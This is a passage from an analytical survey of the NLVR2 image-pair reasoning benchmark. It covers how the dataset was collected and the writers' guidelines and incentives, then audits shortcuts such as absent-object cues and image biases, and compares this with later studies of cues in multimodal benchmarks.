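The software split each set of eight photographs at random into four pairs and showed them to a worker. The worker selected two pairs and wrote one sentence that was true of both and false of the other two. Showing photographs in pairs gives a writer more to say, because a sentence can compare the two photographs or state that something is true of both or of only one. The three boxes in each NLVR image had the same purpose.

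In NLVR the researchers chose which drawings the sentence should be true of. With photographs, Suhr and colleagues found that some choices made the task too difficult because workers could not think of any sentence that separated the pairs. In NLVR2 workers therefore chose two of the four pairs themselves, and could look for the easiest of the six possible choices. If the choice had been assigned, many workers would probably have given up or relied on accidental details, such as a sign in the background, when the two pairs had little in common.

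NLVR2's writers chose which photographs went with "true", whereas in NLVR chance determined which drawings did. The content of the photographs could therefore influence the choice, and Suhr and Artzi later found signs that it did.

The researchers used each set of eight in two writing tasks, to get more sentences from photographs they had already paid to collect. Workers could flag a set that should have been removed earlier, for example because it contained duplicates. The researchers withdrew any task that nobody had completed after three days.

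### Discarding disagreements instead of relabelling

Each sentence then became four examples, one for each pair of photographs. A worker saw one example, without the other three pairs, and either labelled it True or False or reported the sentence as nonsensical. Workers reported 1,875 sentences. In 8.5% of the remaining examples, the label disagreed with the writer's selection.

The researchers discarded these examples from NLVR2, whereas for NLVR they had kept them with the new label. If a sentence meant to be true of two image pairs and false of two others turns out to be true of a third, relabelling that example makes "true" the right answer for three of the four examples, or 75%. Discarding it leaves "true" right for two of three, or 67%. This probably explains much of why "true" is correct more often on NLVR's public test set (56.2%) than on NLVR2's (51.1%). Discarding examples made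 the dataset smaller, but photographs were easier to find in large numbers than good NLVR sentences had been to write.

In 11.5% of the examples, the worker who checked the label happened to be the one who wrote the sentence. These workers agreed with the original selection 96.7% of the time, compared with 90.8% for other workers, so some mislabelled examples probably got through because their writer made the same mistake twice.

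The researchers were stricter with the 20% of examples set aside for development and testing. They collected four more labels for each and removed the example if two or more of the new labels disagreed with the existing one. They also kept all examples from the same eight photographs in the same set, so that no test photographs would appear in training with another sentence. This left 86,373 examples for training and about 7,000 each for development, a public test set and an unreleased test set.

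According to the *NLVR2* page on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, each example's identifier in the published files records which set of eight images, which of the set's four pairs and which of its two sentences the example came from. Anyone can therefore group the examples by sentence to measure consistency.

### Six kinds of sentence to avoid

The guidelines listed six kinds of sentence for workers to avoid. Suhr and colleagues explain in detail why the rule about missing objects exists. The reasons given here for the other five rules follow from what the dataset is meant to test.

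| What to avoid | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A subjective opinion | The dog's fur has a nice color pattern. | People can reasonably disagree, so the label is unreliable. |
| A property of the photograph | A cat's paw is cut off at the edge of each picture. | The sentence is about the framing of the picture and not about the scene. |
| Text in the photograph | Both trains are numbered 72. | A system only has to read the number. |
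| An object missing from the unselected pairs | There is a cup on top of a chair. | If only the selected pairs contain a chair, the absent-object shortcut works on the others. |
| The mere presence of one object | There is a hammer. | A system only has to recognise a hammer. |
| A disjunction over the two images | The left image contains a penguin, and the right image contains a rock. | A system can check each image separately, and each check involves only one object. |

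The name of the last rule is a little confusing, because a disjunction normally uses "or" and the example uses "and". The example breaks the rule because it makes two unrelated claims, one about each photograph, without comparing the photographs.

The guidelines allowed sentences of the last two kinds if they also required other reasoning. "There is a hammer" was not acceptable, but a writer could say that a hammer lies to the left of two identical wrenches. Similarly, one sentence in NLVR2 describes a single vulture standing and facing left in one image and a group of "at least eight vultures" in the other. It makes a separate claim about each image, but a system has to count the birds and work out which way one of them is facing. The other four kinds had no such exception, since a system could still notice that a chair is missing if the sentence also included a count.

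Most of the list deals with accidental differences. A worker who wants to finish quickly looks for anything that the selected pairs share and the others lack, and photographs contain many such details, like a cropped paw, a number painted on a train or a chair in the background. The NLVR drawings contained no text, the program never cropped an object, and shuffling kept workers from relying on an object that appeared only in the selected images. NLVR therefore needed only two rules about wording, while NLVR2 needed a list of forbidden topics.

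The six rules are meant to make a system that looks at the photographs check more than one detail, not to guard against language priors. None of them concerns words that give away the answer, as "nobody" and other negations did in SNLI. Such a rule was unnecessary because every word of a sentence appears with both answers, as the words of a question do in a balanced pair.

Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj treat two kinds of shortcut as one when they write that pairing each sentence with several labelled image pairs "minimizes shortcut learning". Pairing removes the shortcuts in the text but not the absent-object shortcut.

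### Tests, bonuses and access to more work

Writers had a reason to break these rules, since the forbidden sentences are the easiest to write. A worker paid per task finishes sooner by writing "there is a hammer" than by comparing the positions of four hammers. Suhr and colleagues used training, pay and access to work to discourage this.

To qualify to write sentences for the dataset, workers first went through six tutorial questions about the task and the guidelines. They then judged whether each of nineteen sentences followed the guidelines, based on two sets of image pairs that the researchers had picked. Finally, they wrote a sentence, which the researchers checked by hand. Workers who only checked labels took a shorter test of eight examples.

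The writing took place in rounds. After each round, the researchers sampled twenty sentences from each worker and counted how many followed the guidelines.

| Sentences that followed the guidelines | Bonus | Access to tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more of 20 (at least 75%) | Full bonus for every sentence in the round | The entire pool from then on |
| 10 to 14 of 20 (50% to 75%) | Slightly lower bonus for every sentence in the round | No change |
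| Fewer than 10 of 20 | None | No change |

New workers could choose from only a limited number of tasks, so passing the 75% mark once was worth more than that round's bonus. The bonus covered every sentence, and workers could not know which twenty the researchers would read, so being careful with only some sentences was a poor strategy.

A sample of twenty is small, though. Suppose that 65% of a worker's sentences follow the guidelines. The number of good sentences in the sample then has a binomial distribution, and the chance of reaching fifteen or more is

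$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.65^{k}\,0.35^{20-k}\approx 0.25$$

So a fairly careless worker would pass about one round in four, and one pass was enough to get access to all of the tasks. A worker with 85% good sentences would pass about 93% of the time. The system therefore rewarded careful workers reliably but didn't keep careless ones out for long. Suhr and colleagues describe the bonuses as a way to encourage varied language, but the system rewarded workers for avoiding bad sentences, and a worker who wrote the same acceptable kind of sentence every time would apparently have earned the full amount.

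Suhr and colleagues later checked a sample of 100 sentences and found that 13% still broke a rule, below the 25% that the bonus scheme allowed.

NLVR2 cost $0.65 for each sentence in the final dataset, or $0.18 for each example. This covers every step from cleaning up the images to checking the labels. Half of the budget went on writing, or about 30 cents for each of the 31,418 sentences collected. NLVR cost $5,526 in total, or about $1.39 per sentence, even though it had no photographs to collect and only ten workers to manage.

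### Two later ways of keeping writers on the subject

Researchers have since reused compare-and-contrast writing for other datasets and changed how they control the writers.

In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) closely followed the NLVR2 method to build MaRVL, a dataset in Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. Native speakers chose the concepts and found the photographs, following NLVR2's criteria for interesting images. A writer saw eight photographs of the same concept in four random pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two.

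MaRVL replaced the list of things to avoid with one main rule, that the sentence had to centre on the concept the photographs had in common. The rule was meant to keep writers from relying on "oversimplified cues". Every photograph in the set shows the concept, so a sentence that only mentions its presence can't separate the pairs, much as "there is a blue triangle" couldn't separate the drawings in NLVR. Writers could still use other differences between the photographs, such as whether people are present. One Swahili sentence states that one picture shows several people wearing a *leso*, a kind of cloth, and the other shows a *leso* without people.

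MaRVL also used a different kind of writer, hiring professional linguists who were mostly translators. The researchers trained them and paid £0.60 per sentence. When a second person disagreed with a label, the sentence went back to its writer for revision. Revising the sentence keeps the example and the balance between true and false labels, but it takes more work than discarding the example. The method suits a small dataset like MaRVL, which has 1,411 different sentences compared with 29,680 in NLVR2.

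Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, restored much of the control that NLVR2 had lost. They used COCO photographs, in which people had already marked and named the objects. Their software picked two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and found two photographs that each contained exactly one of each. It left out photographs in which either object was very small. The writer then completed a sentence such as "The cat is ___ the laptop" with one of 71 listed spatial relations, so that it was true of one photograph and false of the other.

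This format rules out most of the sentences on NLVR2's list, since a writer can't express an opinion, mention a sign or describe the picture's framing. Both photographs contain a cat and a laptop, so a system can't answer False just by noticing that one of the objects is missing. The researchers chose the template partly to keep writers from adding descriptions that would separate the photographs in some other way.

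This control makes the sentences less varied, since every sentence relates one object to another and none counts objects or compares two images. Controlling the objects also did not settle all disagreements about whether a sentence is true. A plant may be to the left of a bench for the viewer but to the right of it for someone sitting on the bench. The researchers told workers to accept a sentence if it was true from either point of view, but they still removed about 14% of the examples, going from 12,809 to 10,972, because too few checkers agreed with the original label. Since they removed examples one at a time, some sentences may have kept only their true photograph or only their false one, so those sentences would again appear with only one answer.

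## Auditing NLVR2: broken rules, absent objects and image-only cues

Suhr and colleagues checked a sample of 100 NLVR2 development sentences and found that 13 broke a writing rule, most often by naming an object that was missing from the unselected pairs.

According to one such sentence, one of the images has at least two golf balls near a hole with a flagpole in it, but neither photograph in the pair contains a hole or a flagpole. A system that detects that they are missing can answer False without counting balls or judging how far they are from the hole.

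The workers who checked the labels saw one pair of photographs at a time, so they could not know that the flagpole was missing from the other unselected pair too. Workers can also agree on a label easily when the flagpole is missing, so these sentences probably passed the check more often than subtle ones.

The label still can't be predicted from the sentence alone, because the sentence appears with both labels. The shortcut requires the word "flagpole" and a quick look at the photographs, but no compositional reasoning.

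The paper uses the figure of 13% for two different things. In an appendix on data collection, it is the share of sentences that broke any rule. In an appendix of common questions, "around 13%" is the share that mention objects found only in the selected images. Both can be right only if every violation was of this one kind, but the paper calls it the most common kind, which suggests there were others. The true share of absent-object sentences in the sample is therefore probably below 13%. With 13 violations spread over six rules, the most common kind must account for at least three, so the share is between 3% and 13%.

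A sample of 100 is also small. The 95% confidence interval around 13% runs from about 8% to 21%.

### What the absent-object shortcut is worth

Suhr and colleagues defend the dataset by arguing that the shortcut works only when the answer is False. Such sentences often contain other conditions, so when the flagpole is there, a system still has to count the balls and check their position before it can answer True.

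That holds for a system that checks everything before answering True. But a system that answers True whenever it finds all the named objects is also always right on these sentences. The flagpole appears in the selected pairs and in neither of the unselected ones, so no pair has a flagpole but the wrong number of balls. None of the sentence's photographs test its further conditions.

The value of the shortcut is easy to estimate, although the paper does not do so. Assume perfect object detection, equal numbers of True and False examples, and a share *v* of sentences with the absent-object fault. Suppose a system answers False when a named object is missing and True otherwise. It gets every example right on the faulty sentences. On the others it finds all the objects every time, always answers True and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

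$$v\cdot 1+(1-v)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12+\tfrac{v}{2}$$

At *v* = 13% this comes to 56.5%.

Now suppose that the system takes the defence seriously and guesses whenever nothing is missing. On the faulty sentences it gets all the False examples and half the True ones, so its accuracy is

$$v\cdot\tfrac34+(1-v)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12+\tfrac{v}{4}$$

or about 53%. The defence therefore halves the value of the shortcut, but only for a system that does not answer True by default. A system trained on NLVR2 could easily pick up that habit.

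The system that answers True by default would score between 54% and 60.5% if *v* were between 8% and 21%, and 51.5% if *v* were 3%. These figures would be less exact for real sentences. A sentence saying there are no dogs on a sofa can be true because the dogs are missing, so the rule would get it wrong. But some sentences name an object that is missing from just one of the unselected pairs, which would raise the system's score slightly.

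Consistency does not reveal the shortcut either, because the same system would answer all four pairs correctly for every faulty sentence, giving it a consistency of at least 13%.

### What systems scored in 2019

A score of 56.5% is poor compared with the 96% that people get, but high compared with the scores of the systems Suhr and colleagues tested. The systems' results on the public test set are shown below.

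| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always True | 51.1 | 4.2 |
| Text only | 51.1 | 4.2 |
| Image only | 51.9 | 7.4 |
| Simple network with text and images | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| N2NMN | 51.1 | 5.0 |
| FiLM | 52.1 | 9.8 |
| MAC | 51.4 | 11.4 |
| Object-count classifier | 54.8 | 11.5 |
| People | 96.3 | – |

N2NMN, FiLM and MAC, three networks designed for visual reasoning, had done well on questions about computer-generated scenes. On NLVR2, none of them beat always answering True by more than a point.

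The best system was much cruder. It ran an object detector over both photographs, picked out the phrases in the sentence that contained numbers, and learned which combinations of phrase and detected count went with the label True. The detector was trained on COCO, whose 80 object types include neither gorillas nor acorns, so it could not recognise many of the objects in NLVR2.

Its 54.8% falls between the two estimates for the absent-object shortcut. It may have used the shortcut, or it may have gained its few points by counting. Either way, in 2019 a system with a perfect detector and no compositional reasoning could have led the table on both measures. A score of about 55% on NLVR2 was therefore no evidence of the ability the benchmark was meant to test.

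The simple network that received both inputs got 94.3% of the training examples right and MAC got 87.4%, so most of the low scores were not due to weak networks. Both could memorise the examples but learned almost nothing that carried over to new ones. The text-only network could not memorise them and scored 50.8% in training, because the same sentence appeared repeatedly with opposite labels.

The human accuracy figure for NLVR2 is slightly inflated. Suhr and colleagues averaged the accuracy of 68 workers who had each judged at least 100 examples written by other people. The average was 93.1% before they removed the examples on which the checkers disagreed, and 96.1% afterwards. Part of the original gap between people and a perfect score came from ambiguous sentences, but removing those examples also helps any system tested on NLVR2.

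### Cues in the photographs

Because the writers chose which pairs to describe, any pairs that attracted them would be labelled True more often whatever the sentence.

Suhr and Artzi tested for this with image pairs that appear more than once, usually with one sentence from each of the two writing tasks. If the pairs had been chosen at random, the two labels would have matched half the time. Of the 33,866 training pairs used exactly twice, 62.8% had the same label both times, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance in so many pairs.

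Their explanation is that writers look for something two pairs have in common, so they tend to select the two most alike. Whether a pair is selected then depends on the other three pairs on the screen. A system tested on NLVR2 is given only one pair at a time, so it might be unable to use this bias.

A few pairs appeared by chance in more than one set of eight, which makes them more informative. The table shows the share of pairs that had the same label every time.

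| Times a pair was used | Number of pairs | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,866 | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 345 | 25.0% | 37.1% |
| 4 | 377 | 12.5% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 9 | 3.1% | 11.1% |

For pairs used three times, the text of the report understates how many would have one label throughout by chance. It gives about 43 of the 345 pairs, but the correct number is 86, as in the report's own table. Three labels can agree by being all True or all False, so the chance is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The observed number was 128, about one and a half times the number expected by chance, not the three times implied by 43.

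The pairs used four times allow a rough check on the explanation, though Suhr and Artzi do not use them this way. Each such pair probably came from two different sets, with two sentences each. If only the other pairs on the screen mattered, the two labels within a set would match 62.8% of the time, and two sets with matching labels would agree with each other half the time. All four labels would then be the same for 0.628 × 0.628 × 0.5, or about 20% of pairs. The observed share was 27.3%, so something about the photographs themselves also seems to have attracted or put off writers, unless the two sets also shared other photographs.

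One example in the report suggests what that might be. Five sentences about the same pair of photographs had the same label, and all five were about two penguins, mostly about them standing together or being the only ones in an image. When a picture has one obvious thing to describe, writers probably describe it.

Suhr and Artzi worked out a worst case for how much a system could gain by ignoring the sentence. Their predictor gives each image pair its most common label, and it scored 83.5% on the development set. That overstates what a real system could gain, because the predictor takes its labels from the development set itself, so it is always right on a pair that appears only once.

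The development set has 6,982 examples: 3,562 belong to pairs that appear twice with the same label, 2,300 to pairs that appear once with each label, and 1,120 to pairs that appear only once. The predictor gets every example right except half of the 2,300, which gives 83.5%. If writers had chosen their pairs by tossing a coin, about half of the repeated pairs would have had one of each label, and the predictor would still have scored about 79%. So the bias accounts for only four or five points of the 83.5%, and no real system could reach that score this way without already having the answers.

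### Testing models on balanced photographs

Suhr and Artzi then made the 2,300 examples into a balanced subset, in which every image pair appears twice, once with each label, so a system that uses only the photographs scores exactly 50%. They made the same kind of subset for both test sets, along with an unbalanced one from the image pairs that appear more than once with the same label. A model that relies on the photographs alone should do worse on the balanced subset than on the unbalanced one.

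They tried this with VisualBERT and LXMERT, two networks pretrained on large collections of captioned photographs and then trained on NLVR2. Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues later ran the same test in *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021), using an LXMERT they had retrained from its published code. They could not reproduce the original score, so their version is weaker overall.

| Model | Test set | All | Balanced | Unbalanced |
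|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Public | 67.0 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
| VisualBERT | Unreleased | 67.3 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| LXMERT | Public | 74.5 | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| LXMERT | Unreleased | 76.2 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| LXMERT, retrained | Public | 71.3 | 70.3 | 72.5 |

The models lost about a point on the balanced photographs in the public test set and nothing in the unreleased set. Shevchenko and colleagues concluded that neither LXMERT nor their modified versions relied on image biases to an undesirable degree. That seems fair, although "no reliance" would be too strong, because the balanced score is the lower of the two in four of the five rows, and the gap on the public test set is between two and three points. With subsets of this size, though, sampling error alone could produce a gap of a point or more.

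More recent experiments support the same conclusion. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained LXMERT on NLVR2 with only the photographs, only the sentences, or both, using up to 64,000 examples. Networks trained on only the photographs or only the sentences never did better than chance. It is evidently hard for a network to learn what attracts writers to certain pairs of photographs from single pairs.

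Ma and Narayanan infer that all the information a model can learn from NLVR2 is synergy, meaning information available only when the image and text are combined. For VQA v2, they estimate that about 6% of the usable information is synergy and about two thirds is available from the question but not from the image. They estimated the VQA v2 figures with a small network on top of fixed image and text features, so a stronger model might find more synergy.

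But synergy includes both working out whether two golf balls lie near a hole and noticing that the sentence mentions a flagpole when the photograph has none. Even a dataset made up entirely of absent-object sentences could be all synergy.

### What a failed baseline can't rule out

The same problem affects any baseline that is given only part of the input. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a version of SNLI that is built much like NLVR2. They made three copies of every example, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. Each hypothesis then appeared with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only model could beat chance, but a model given both parts could read the answer in the premise.

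NLVR2's text-only baseline fails for the same reason. Its score confirms that the balancing worked, but it can't reveal shortcuts that also use the photographs.

A premise-only model would have exposed the trick in this artificial dataset at once. The corresponding test in NLVR2, the image-only baseline, would not detect the absent-object shortcut, because a golf course's missing flagpole is a cue only when the sentence mentions flagpoles. Feng and colleagues' other artificial dataset, which splits code words between the two sentences, is a closer parallel.

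In their experiment, adding the last noun of the premise let a hypothesis-only model solve 15% of the SNLI examples it had previously got wrong, so a shortcut can need very little of the second input. The equivalent for NLVR2 would be a list of the objects in the photographs. The object-count classifier was a rough version of such a test, and it was the only system in the 2019 table that did clearly better than chance. For a dataset like NLVR2, a baseline that crudely combines both inputs is more informative than two baselines that each use only one.

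Feng and colleagues also warn against using partial-input models to build a dataset. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about how a described situation continues, used wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of such models. BERT, which was much stronger than those models and saw the full input, then solved the test easily.

A baseline can also fail because the network never learned anything. In Ma and Narayanan's experiments, some networks stayed at chance even when they received complete NLVR2 examples, and those that did learn typically needed around 2,500 complete examples before their scores began to improve. In 2019, N2NMN also scored no better than always answering True, even with both inputs. A network's failure with only the sentence or only the image is therefore weak evidence that the input contains no cues to the answer.

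### Changing the test items slightly

Another way to look for shortcuts is to alter the examples and check whether a model's answers change when they should. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. For NLVR2, they made a small change to test examples that usually reversed the label. For most of the datasets, researchers who had built the original made the changes.

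One NLVR2 sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image, and is true of its photographs. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues wrote three false versions: one with cats instead of dogs, one with three dogs instead of two, and one with dogs of different colours. They also kept the sentence and replaced a photograph with a similar one from the web. Edits like these produced 994 altered examples in 479 groups.

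LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original examples and 61.1% on the altered ones. It got every example right, including the original, in only 30.1% of the groups. The paper attributes this to models having learned simple rules that work on the ordinary test data because of gaps in that data.

This is the nearest thing to a second audit of NLVR2, but it does not measure the absent-object shortcut. The shortcut works perfectly on some of the changes. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" while keeping the photographs produces a new absent-object sentence, which a system gets right by finding no cats. The shortcut fails when two dogs are changed to three. The overall score mixes the two kinds of change, so a separate score for each would show more about what LXMERT was doing.

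The altered examples might also be harder for everybody. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues tested people on four of their ten datasets, not including NLVR2, and found that they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the altered examples. A 15-point drop is much larger than any of these, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) provides better evidence that some progress on NLVR2 came from gaps in the data. It compares several networks of the same generation on the altered examples. LXMERT again lost around 15 points, and models that had done much better than LXMERT on the ordinary test did no better than it on these examples. If the altered examples were simply harder, all the models should have dropped, but the better ones should have kept some of their lead.

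Such tests can only reveal weaknesses. As Gardner, Basmova and colleagues acknowledge, passing them shows that a model handles these particular changes, but not the many others that nobody has tried.

### Scores since 2019

Accuracy on the public test set has risen a great deal.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Object-count classifier (2019) | 54.8 |
| VisualBERT (2019) | 67.0 |
| LXMERT (2019) | 74.5 |
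| UNITER (2019) | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 86.5 |
| People | 96.3 |

UNITER is a larger network than LXMERT and was trained on many more captions. Qwen3.5-4B is an openly available model that takes both text and images. It is small by 2026 standards, so larger models may well do better. *Visual Tokens on Demand* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports the Qwen3.5-4B score, measured with the model's step-by-step reasoning mode off.

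The absent-object shortcut cannot explain scores like these. To reach 86.5% by using the shortcut and guessing on the rest, a system would need 73% of the sentences to have the fault. The estimate is 13%, and the top of its confidence interval is 21%. The shortcut could still inflate scores by a few points. If Qwen3.5-4B got every faulty example right, it would have scored about 84.5% on the rest. Under the same assumption, LXMERT's score would fall from 74.5% to about 71%. In 2019, the shortcut was worth more points than the best system's entire lead over chance.

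Rahman and colleagues' study of how much image data a model needs also shows how much visual detail NLVR2 requires. A model like Qwen splits each image into small units called tokens, and at full resolution an NLVR2 example took about 1,649 of them. A small add-on network that chose a lower resolution for each photograph, depending on the sentence, cut this to 89, and accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 82.8%. When the resolutions were assigned at random, accuracy was 70.0%. Most sentences apparently do not depend on fine detail, provided the model gets enough detail in the right photograph. That fits a dataset in which a model can judge many sentences largely by recognising the objects, though low resolution is often enough for counting objects such as dogs too.

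There are two more reasons for caution about recent scores. First, as with VQA v2, a model may have been trained on the public answers. The unreleased test set would guard against this, but Rahman and colleagues used the public one. Second, other researchers still train their models on NLVR2 itself. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, adds a small True-or-False classifier to a network and tunes it on the task. A model trained this way can also learn the habits of NLVR2's writers, including how often the answer is False when an object is missing.

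Nobody seems to have repeated the count of broken rules since 2019. A reader could do it quickly by looking at the four image pairs for each sentence and noting which named objects are missing from the unselected pairs. With 500 sentences instead of 100, a result of 13% would have a confidence interval of roughly 10% to 16%. Recording the type of each violation would also show which of the two 13% figures is right.

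## Counting the kinds of reasoning a sentence needs

Besides looking for shortcuts around the reasoning NLVR2 should test, Suhr and colleagues checked how much of that reasoning its sentences call for. They read 800 sentences from the development set and marked which linguistic phenomena each contained, such as an exact number, a comparison or a "not". For comparison, they used earlier counts for 200 VQA questions and 200 NLVR sentences, and read 200 questions from GQA, a benchmark in which a program wrote questions about photographs. The table shows the percentage of sentences containing each phenomenon.

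| Phenomenon | Wording in an NLVR2 sentence | VQA | GQA | NLVR | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | "six rolls" | 11.5 | 0 | 66 | 41.1 |
| Soft count, which sets a limit | "no more than two cheetahs" | 1 | 0 | 16 | 23.6 |
| Existential (something exists) | "there are" | 11.5 | 16.5 | 88 | 23.6 |
| Universal (true of every one) | "on top of each post" | 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| Coordination (joined parts) | "and" | 5 | 21.5 | 17 | 33.3 |
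| Coreference (two phrases for the same thing) | "each other" | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 14.6 |
| Spatial relation | "near a laptop" | 42.5 | 43 | 66 | 49 |
| Comparative | "more birds" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Presupposition (something taken for granted) | "the dessert" | 80 | 79 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| Negation | "not touching the ground" | 1 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

One sentence can contain several of these, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

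NLVR2 has far more counting, joining and comparing than the two question benchmarks. Exact counts are even more common in NLVR. Suhr and colleagues attribute this to its few shapes and colours, which left writers with little to describe except how many objects there were. NLVR2's writers had more to describe and used 7,457 different words, compared with 262 in NLVR.

Presupposition is the one phenomenon much more common in VQA and GQA than in NLVR2. "What color is the dog?" assumes there is a dog, so the question reveals part of the image. An NLVR2 sentence usually asserts that the dog is there, so it is false if the dog is missing. This keeps the sentence from revealing what is in the image, but it also makes the absent-object shortcut possible.

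Suhr and colleagues report that spatial relations are significantly more common in NLVR2 than in VQA or GQA, using a chi-squared test at the 5% level. The published percentages do not support this. Spatial relations appear in 49% of 800 NLVR2 sentences and 42.5% of 200 VQA sentences, which gives a statistic of about 2.7, below the required 3.84. The difference from GQA is even smaller. The paper also does not report how often two readers agreed on which phenomena a sentence contained.

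The table also cannot show that compare-and-contrast writing produced the richer language. NLVR2 also differs from VQA in its photographs, in using statements instead of questions, and in showing two images at a time. The second image by itself can prompt phrases such as "in both images", which count as universal.

### How a sentence uses its two photographs

To see what the second photograph added, Suhr and colleagues took 200 of the 800 sentences and marked how each one used the pair.

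| What the sentence requires | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the pair as a whole | 39.5 | One sliding door is closed. |
| Something in the left or right image by name | 26.5 | The left image contains exactly two dogs. |
| A property in at least one image | 19 | In one image, hyenas fight with a big cat. |
| A property in both images | 11 | There are people walking in both images. |
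| A comparison between the images | 6 | There are more mammals in the image on the right. |
| A property in exactly one image | 3 | Only one image shows warthogs butting heads. |

The six shares add up to 105%, or 102% without the last row, which the paper's prose leaves out. Some sentences must therefore have received more than one label. The example of a comparison, for instance, also mentions the right-hand image.

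Only 12 of the 200 sampled sentences (6%) compare the two photographs, although allowing comparison was one reason for showing photographs in pairs. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Sentences in the largest group describe the pair almost as one big picture, though a system may still have to add up what it finds in the two halves. For a sentence about only the left image, a system can ignore the right one.

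Sentences about "both images" or "one image" fall in between. A system can check each photograph separately and then combine two yes-or-no answers, which is easier than comparing two counts.

### Why a complex sentence can have an easy answer

These counts describe the sentences, but a system's task also depends on the photographs paired with them. One NLVR2 sentence states that each image contains only one wolf and that all images include snowy backdrops. It has a universal, an exact count and a coordination. But if the two unselected pairs showed wolves on grass, a system could judge the sentence correctly for all four pairs by looking for snow, without counting wolves.

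Coordination makes this more likely, because a sentence joined by "and" is false if any part is false. The 13% of audited sentences that broke a writing rule could also contain any phenomenon in the table, as the one about at least two golf balls near a flagpole does. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how often an item needs each kind of reasoning. A reader could estimate the true figures more closely by deleting one condition at a time from a sentence and checking whether any of its labels change.

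Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, give an example from SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of general image understanding. The question asks which object in the image has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. It seems to require finding the blanket and working out what is under it. But a person who sees only the question and options will choose the horse, because it is the only option with a back that would carry a blanket. A person who sees only the photograph and options will also choose it, because mounted horses fill the picture.

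To find such items, the researchers took 1,000 questions each from SEED-Bench and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ScienceQA (school science) and MMMU (college-level problems). They kept only questions that most people could answer when shown the image, question and options. Five people then answered each question from the image and options, and five answered it from the question text and options. The researchers counted an input as sufficient if at least three of the five people given it were right.

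This measures what an item needs more directly than a list of phenomena does, but guessing can distort it. If five people guess independently among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, as in some ScienceQA questions, this happens half the time, and the item then looks answerable from one input when it isn't. Agreement between annotators was also only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.56 for the image condition and 0.63 for the text condition.

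### Swapping the image or the question

Testing models without one of the inputs is cheaper than testing people. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, did this for 23 benchmarks, using a method that works on any finished model. They ran each benchmark four times:

- with the correct image and question
- with the image replaced by one from another item
- with the question replaced by one from another item
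- with both replaced

The answer options stayed in place throughout. When both the image and the question are replaced, a model's score comes from the options and luck. Any gain over that score when only the image is replaced comes from the question, and any gain when only the question is replaced comes from the image. The rest of the normal score depends on having both.

The researchers swapped inputs instead of blanking them because a blank image is unlike anything a model normally receives and can make it behave unpredictably. For their main results, they took a majority vote among three sizes of Cambrian-1, an openly available model from 2024, to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. The table shows the vote's accuracy on four benchmarks.

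| Benchmark | Nothing swapped | Image swapped | Question swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object in the photograph?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general abilities) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |

The models kept most of their AI2D score when given the wrong diagram, and lost only ten points on MMBench when given the wrong question. In one of the study's wrong-question examples, the original question asks about the relationship between two creatures, with the options competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. When asked where a giraffe is instead, the model still chose "symbiotic", because the picture and the options together show what the original question must have been.

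Models gained little from the image alone or the text alone on only four of the 23 benchmarks: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. POPE and MME use yes-or-no questions and include both answers for the same images, much as NLVR2 pairs each sentence with both labels. Madaan and colleagues recommend this design as the simplest way to make both inputs necessary. But a task that needs both inputs can still be simple. POPE's questions only require checking whether a named object is in the photograph, and the same check is enough for the absent-object shortcut.

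The study claims that benchmarks built to remove text cues have introduced image cues instead. Besides MMBench, it lists seven other benchmarks on which models gain from the image alone, including TextVQA, ChartQA and MMMU-Pro. The gains are real, but the study can't show that removing text cues caused them, because it does not compare benchmarks before and after the change.

MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro allow a rough comparison. For the smallest Cambrian model, the gain from the question alone fell from ten points on MMMU to two or three on MMMU-Pro, while the gain from the image alone was three or four points on both. The revision reduced the text cue without adding much of an image cue. Other benchmarks may have had image cues all along that nobody checked for.

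Madaan and colleagues also found that larger models were often better at answering from a single input. On AI2D, accuracy with the wrong diagram rose from 56% for the smallest Cambrian to 64% for the largest. They ask whether higher benchmark scores reflect any progress in combining images and text, and their own figures suggest that some do. On the Chinese MMBench, the smallest Cambrian scored 76% normally and 68% with the wrong question, while Qwen3-VL, a model from late 2025, scored 88% and 75%. So the part of the score that needed the right question grew from 8 points to 13.

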